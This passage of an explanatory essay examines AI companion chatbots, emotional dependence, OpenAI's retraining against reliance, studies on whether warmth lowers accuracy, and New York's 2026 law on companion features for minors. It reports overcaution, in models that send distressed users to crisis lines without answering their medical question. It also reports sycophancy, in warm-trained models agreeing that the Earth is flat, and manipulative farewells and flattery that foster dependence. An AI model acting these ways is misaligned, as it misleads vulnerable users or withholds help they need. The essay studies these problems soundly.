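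The longest randomised trials of everyday chatbot use described here lasted only four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months but wasn't randomised. People who were more involved with chatbots at the end of the study had lower wellbeing, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. The links were weak, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same time, so people may have seen less of their friends because of the chatbot, or turned to the chatbot because they had fewer friends to see.

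In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than thirty of these assistants. The people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for one day (by 0.10 standard deviations) and spent time with more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Their general mood didn't change.

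But 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not comfort, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the ban they asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. So a chatbot can displace human contact by being useful, even if it isn't warm. Participants knew which group they were in, though, and people who give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable.

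### Whether benefit and dependence have the same source

Feeling understood seems to contribute both to the benefit of warm conversation and to dependence on it. It helps explain why companion chatbots relieve loneliness, and it accounted for much of the shift towards asking an agreeable chatbot rather than friends for advice. If a conversation makes somebody feel better, they have a reason to come back, and no design can remove that reason without removing the benefit. Therapists accept this kind of reliance in their clients.

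Much of what turns reliance into dependence, however, isn't needed for people to benefit. A chatbot can make people feel understood without endorsing everything they do, claiming feelings or making them feel guilty for leaving. In the experiments, agreement rather than a warm tone made people want to return, and the relationship-seeking versions increased attachment without improving anyone's health. A chatbot's constant availability is harder to classify because it is a large part of what users value but also lets the chatbot take the place of other people.

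Benefit and dependence overlap, but they don't come from a single feature. A chatbot can flatter users and use manipulative farewells without resembling a therapist, so a rule against simulated therapy doesn't address either problem. The rule may even discourage companies from borrowing the parts of therapy that limit dependence, such as agreeing on a goal, reviewing progress and preparing for the sessions to end.

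## Whether the therapy-like parts can be designed out

A developer can remove manipulative farewells from a chatbot without taking anything useful away from its users. Flattery is harder to remove because people like it and come back for it. Sympathy, exercises and plans are harder still, because they may be the parts that help. So a developer who wants a chatbot to be less like a therapist has to decide what users can do without.

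### OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model, then a version of GPT-5, partly to discourage what it calls emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this as a user becoming so exclusively attached to the model that their relationships with people, wellbeing or responsibilities suffer. The definition excludes people who simply enjoy talking to ChatGPT.

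OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Such rare cases are hard to count accurately. Suppose that 1,500 in a million users really are attached, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 attached users and about 5,000 others. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

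To retrain the model, the company wrote detailed guidelines on good and bad replies. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. In live conversations that suggested emotional reliance, the new model's replies failed to meet the guidelines about 80% less often than the August version's. The reduction was about 65% for conversations about suicide and also for those about psychosis or mania.

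Clinicians also found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. But across the mental health topics they rated, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable. A developer who wants to train a model to respond like a good clinician therefore has to decide whose judgment to follow when clinicians disagree.

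These figures all measure ChatGPT's replies rather than changes in users' lives. A reply that encourages someone to see more of their friends can count as a success whether or not they do. OpenAI didn't report whether fewer users were attached to ChatGPT after the update, or whether those who were attached slept better or saw more people.

In its sample replies, OpenAI discouraged exclusive attachment to the model but kept the warmth, and it included a therapeutic technique in one of them. When a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people, the model says it is glad they enjoy their conversations, but that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier, which a therapist might also ask. Another user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells them this isn't happening, then asks them to name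 five things they can see and to breathe out slowly. Therapists teach exercises like these to anxious clients.

### Test scores in 2026

OpenAI's newer models have scored better on tests of emotional reliance. In March 2026, OpenAI reported results from long simulated conversations, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 for emotional reliance, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.952 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.992. The self-harm score fell from 0.920 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.911 for GPT-5.3 Instant, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tested the newer model with real users.

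OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With teenagers, the model also must not present itself as a substitute for human relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance among teenagers. The test uses especially difficult conversations, so its results don't show how often ordinary teenagers get bad replies.

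Anthropic's reports are less specific about dependence. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of user wellbeing, a broader category. A month earlier, it had found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than previous models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app. This is quick to do, but other companies that build products on the same model write their own instructions, so they wouldn't automatically get the improvement.

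High scores on these tests show only that a model follows its developer's policy. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about OpenAI's measures of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. He also saw no improvement on those measures in that model. A company could get a perfect score with a policy that allowed too much, or with one that made its chatbot useless to anyone in distress.

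### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

If warmth itself made models worse, developers would have a reason to remove it regardless of the law. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. Then they trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

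The warm models gave wrong answers more often on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test and model, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

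Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warm style, not the extra training, caused the errors.

But the training taught the models a warm style that included validating language as well as empathy, informality and words like "we". A model that has learnt to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs. Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and warmth separately in their experiment, and developers would need to do the same in training.

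Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the extra training caused the errors after all. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the replies in their original tone and once with warm versions. If warmth caused the errors, the models trained on the original replies should have stayed accurate. The table shows the average change across the three models on three tests that both studies used, calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

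| Test | Change after training on the original replies | Change after training on warm versions |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7 points | −6 points |
| General knowledge | −7 points | −7 points |
| Medical knowledge | −5 points | −5 points |

In these models, the training did as much damage without warm replies as with them. Training on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests did much less damage, even when every reply was warm.

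The second study seriously challenges the first but doesn't overturn it. Its three models were small, with around 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Ibrahim and colleagues had already noticed that their own smallest model lost some general ability in training. That team ran its comparison with cold replies on larger models, and Shi and colleagues have no equivalent test at that size. Both teams also found that just instructing a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In Shi and colleagues' study, an instruction to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%.

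A more selective instruction avoided that loss. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it scored higher on general knowledge than with any other instruction they tried. They also trained models to use a different tone for each kind of question: warm for emotional support, professional for medicine, direct for mathematics and firm when a user might be fishing for agreement. This raised the rate at which one model, Llama, resisted agreeing with users from 3.7% to 9.6%. It still agreed more than 90% of the time, so the change in tone did not eliminate excessive agreement.

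Companies have since released much more capable models, so these error rates may not apply to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's very low score in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues suggests that a commercial chatbot can respond to vulnerable people without confirming their false beliefs. For developers who find a trade-off between warmth and accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. If this works, it would make a warm chatbot more accurate by making it more like a therapist.

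### What a cold reply could cost

A cold chatbot may harm people in distress, even though making it cold could avoid the problem. The studies of warmth counted wrong answers, but a correct answer may also do harm if it makes the person stop talking. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. If one of them gets a brisk reply and closes the app, there may be no one else who knows anything is wrong.

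The evidence on this risk is indirect. A psychologist in Iftikhar and colleagues' study objected to a chatbot's abrupt referral, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the coldest AI left the most people feeling worse after a goodbye. Neither result shows how many people would give up looking for help.

A cautious model can also fail to give someone the answer they need. Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical questions, and the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes sent the user to crisis services instead of answering. Someone who writes that they are desperate and asks whether two medicines are safe together needs an answer about the medicines, and possibly the crisis line too.

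OpenAI has moved away from this kind of caution in everyday conversation. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says the company used user feedback to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The same model had the highest score for emotional reliance in the March tests, so a chatbot apparently doesn't need to push people away to avoid encouraging dependence.

The choice is hardest when the user is sad, because that is when warm models made the most extra mistakes and when a cold reply probably hurts most. But the mistakes were about facts, and much of what people say late at night contains few facts. A woman who writes that her house feels empty risks little from a warm reply. If she asks how many sleeping pills she can safely take, accuracy matters far more, and the model should be able to stay kind without softening the answer.

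### New York's ban on companion features for minors

New York has tried to remove parts of the relationship by law. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, effective January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). The bill mostly regulates how a chatbot behaves and barely mentions therapy or professionals.

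Some of its prohibitions concern obvious dangers, such as sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and telling a child to keep secrets. Others are about ordinary parts of a relationship. According to the text of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
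- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions, or ask about them, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use personal or health information that the user gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago.

The law covers any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it includes general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots and research or technical assistants are exempt only if they can't respond on other subjects. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

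The law may also affect adults, because those who don't want to prove their age could get the version meant for teenagers. A company may offer the prohibited features only to users it has determined to be adults by an approved method, and a user's own statement isn't enough. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that one of the methods must not rely on government identification.

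The rule about emotions would still allow a fair amount of warmth. If a 16-year-old writes that she feels worthless since her boyfriend left, the chatbot can respond directly to that feeling. But if she only asks for help with an essay and mentions that she has been crying, it is unclear whether the chatbot may ask why. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State called the definition of a chatbot overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

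The restriction on memory could prevent some dependence, because it is harder to feel close to something that forgets your troubles overnight. But it could also disable a safeguard. OpenAI describes a system that combines warning signs from several conversations to help its models recognise danger. Suppose a boy asks about painkillers on Monday and mentions on Wednesday that he has given away his guitar. Neither message might be alarming alone, and a chatbot that may not use Monday's conversation could miss the connection. The bill has no explicit exception for this, but it leaves in force New York's existing law on companion chatbots, which includes a duty to detect signs of self-harm. It also lets the attorney general make rules that could clarify what companies may remember.

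### Four replies to one message

Suppose the woman at two in the morning writes that she has ruined her marriage and can't sleep. A general-purpose chatbot could send any of these replies:

1. *Facts and a referral.* "Trouble sleeping is common after a separation. Try to get up at your usual time and avoid alcohol. If it goes on for several weeks, see a doctor. If you think you might hurt yourself, call or text 988."
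2. *Warm reflection.* "That sounds like a horrible night. You're exhausted, and you keep coming back to what you think you did. Do you want to tell me what happened?"
3. *Reflection and a guided exercise.* "That sounds like a horrible night. 'I ruined my marriage' is a painful thought to lie awake with. Would it help to look at it more closely? Write down what supports it, then what doesn't, including things that were outside your control. Then try to write a sentence that fits both lists."
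4. *A plan with goals and weekly check-ins.* "Would you like to work on this over the next six weeks? We could aim for you to sleep through most nights and to blame yourself less. Start a sleep diary tonight. Every Sunday I'll ask about your sleep and mood, and we'll change the plan if it isn't working."

A single message can only offer an alliance, because the woman would have to agree to Bordin's goals and tasks. The table shows what each reply offers and how different rules would treat it. The claims column represents laws like Tennessee's, the purpose column the Illinois ban on its narrower reading, and the design column Nevada's rule about programming. In the first of the two behaviour columns, the Illinois list of therapeutic communication applies to every chatbot, which no state requires. In the second, the user is a 17-year-old in New York who has written the same thing about a relationship.

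| Reply | Part of the alliance offered | Claims | Purpose | Design | Behaviour: Illinois list for every chatbot | Behaviour: New York, aged 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and a referral | Very little | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguably forbidden | Allowed |
| Warm reflection | Bond | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Reflection and an exercise | Bond and a task | Allowed | Doubtful | Depends on what the company built | Forbidden | Doubtful |
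| Plan with weekly check-ins | Goals, tasks and some bond | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden if the company built it for this | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All four replies, including the six-week plan, follow the rule about claims because none mentions therapy or a therapist. If the first reply began "As your therapist", it would break the rule despite being the least like therapy. A model can follow this rule easily, since it only has to control how it describes itself, but the rule doesn't separate comfort from treatment.

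A rule built on the Illinois list would have the opposite problem, because the list includes "guidance". Even advice about sleep might break the rule, and a chatbot that obeyed it strictly could do little except give the woman a phone number. This is the only rule in the table that clearly forbids warm reflection, and legislators would have to pass something like it to make step 4 of the argument true.

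The design rule can't guide a model during a conversation, because it applies to what people programmed beforehand. Weekly check-ins used to be good evidence of design, since somebody had to build a system that stored scores and sent messages. They are weaker evidence now that OpenAI offers always-on agents called dots, "built to handle everything", because a user could presumably simply ask one for a weekly check-in.

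New York's rules vary in how easy they are to apply. A model can follow "Don't claim to have emotions," and a tester can check whether it did. The twelve-hour limit is also clear, and the fourth reply would break it because the chatbot would have to remember the previous Sunday. "Don't flatter" is much harder to apply, since telling someone that it took courage to write could be either flattery or a fair description.

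### A line between an exercise and a course of treatment

A model can't observe its maker's purpose, so it can't follow the Illinois ban as written. But a developer could turn the ban into instructions not to diagnose, set treatment goals, or track someone's symptoms from one conversation to the next in order to treat them. These instructions would allow the first three replies and forbid the fourth. They also fit the view that therapy is a role, because much of a therapist's responsibility is assessing someone and supervising their progress over several weeks.

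A developer could instead allow only the first two replies and leave out the exercise. Researchers already use checklists to keep human therapists within that limit, so a model could probably stay within it too. But the exercise is the part that gives the woman something to do, and reflections alone have almost no relation to outcomes in human therapy.

The exercise has risks that a therapist would be better placed to notice. If she had an affair that ended the marriage, the thought is largely true, and she may need help with guilt rather than with weighing the evidence. Sleeplessness can also be a sign of mania. Someone with OCD could turn writing the two lists into a nightly ritual. A model could reduce these risks by asking a question or two first, but that would bring it closer to assessing her.

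Forbidding the fourth reply also has a drawback, because goals, reviews and a planned ending limit dependence in human therapy. Without them, the woman could come back every night for a year and get a kind reply and an exercise each time. The developer could reduce that risk by letting the model remember just one thing, when she writes, so that it can respond to signs of dependence. If she has written at two in the morning for the tenth night running, it could tell her so and ask whom she could talk to tomorrow.
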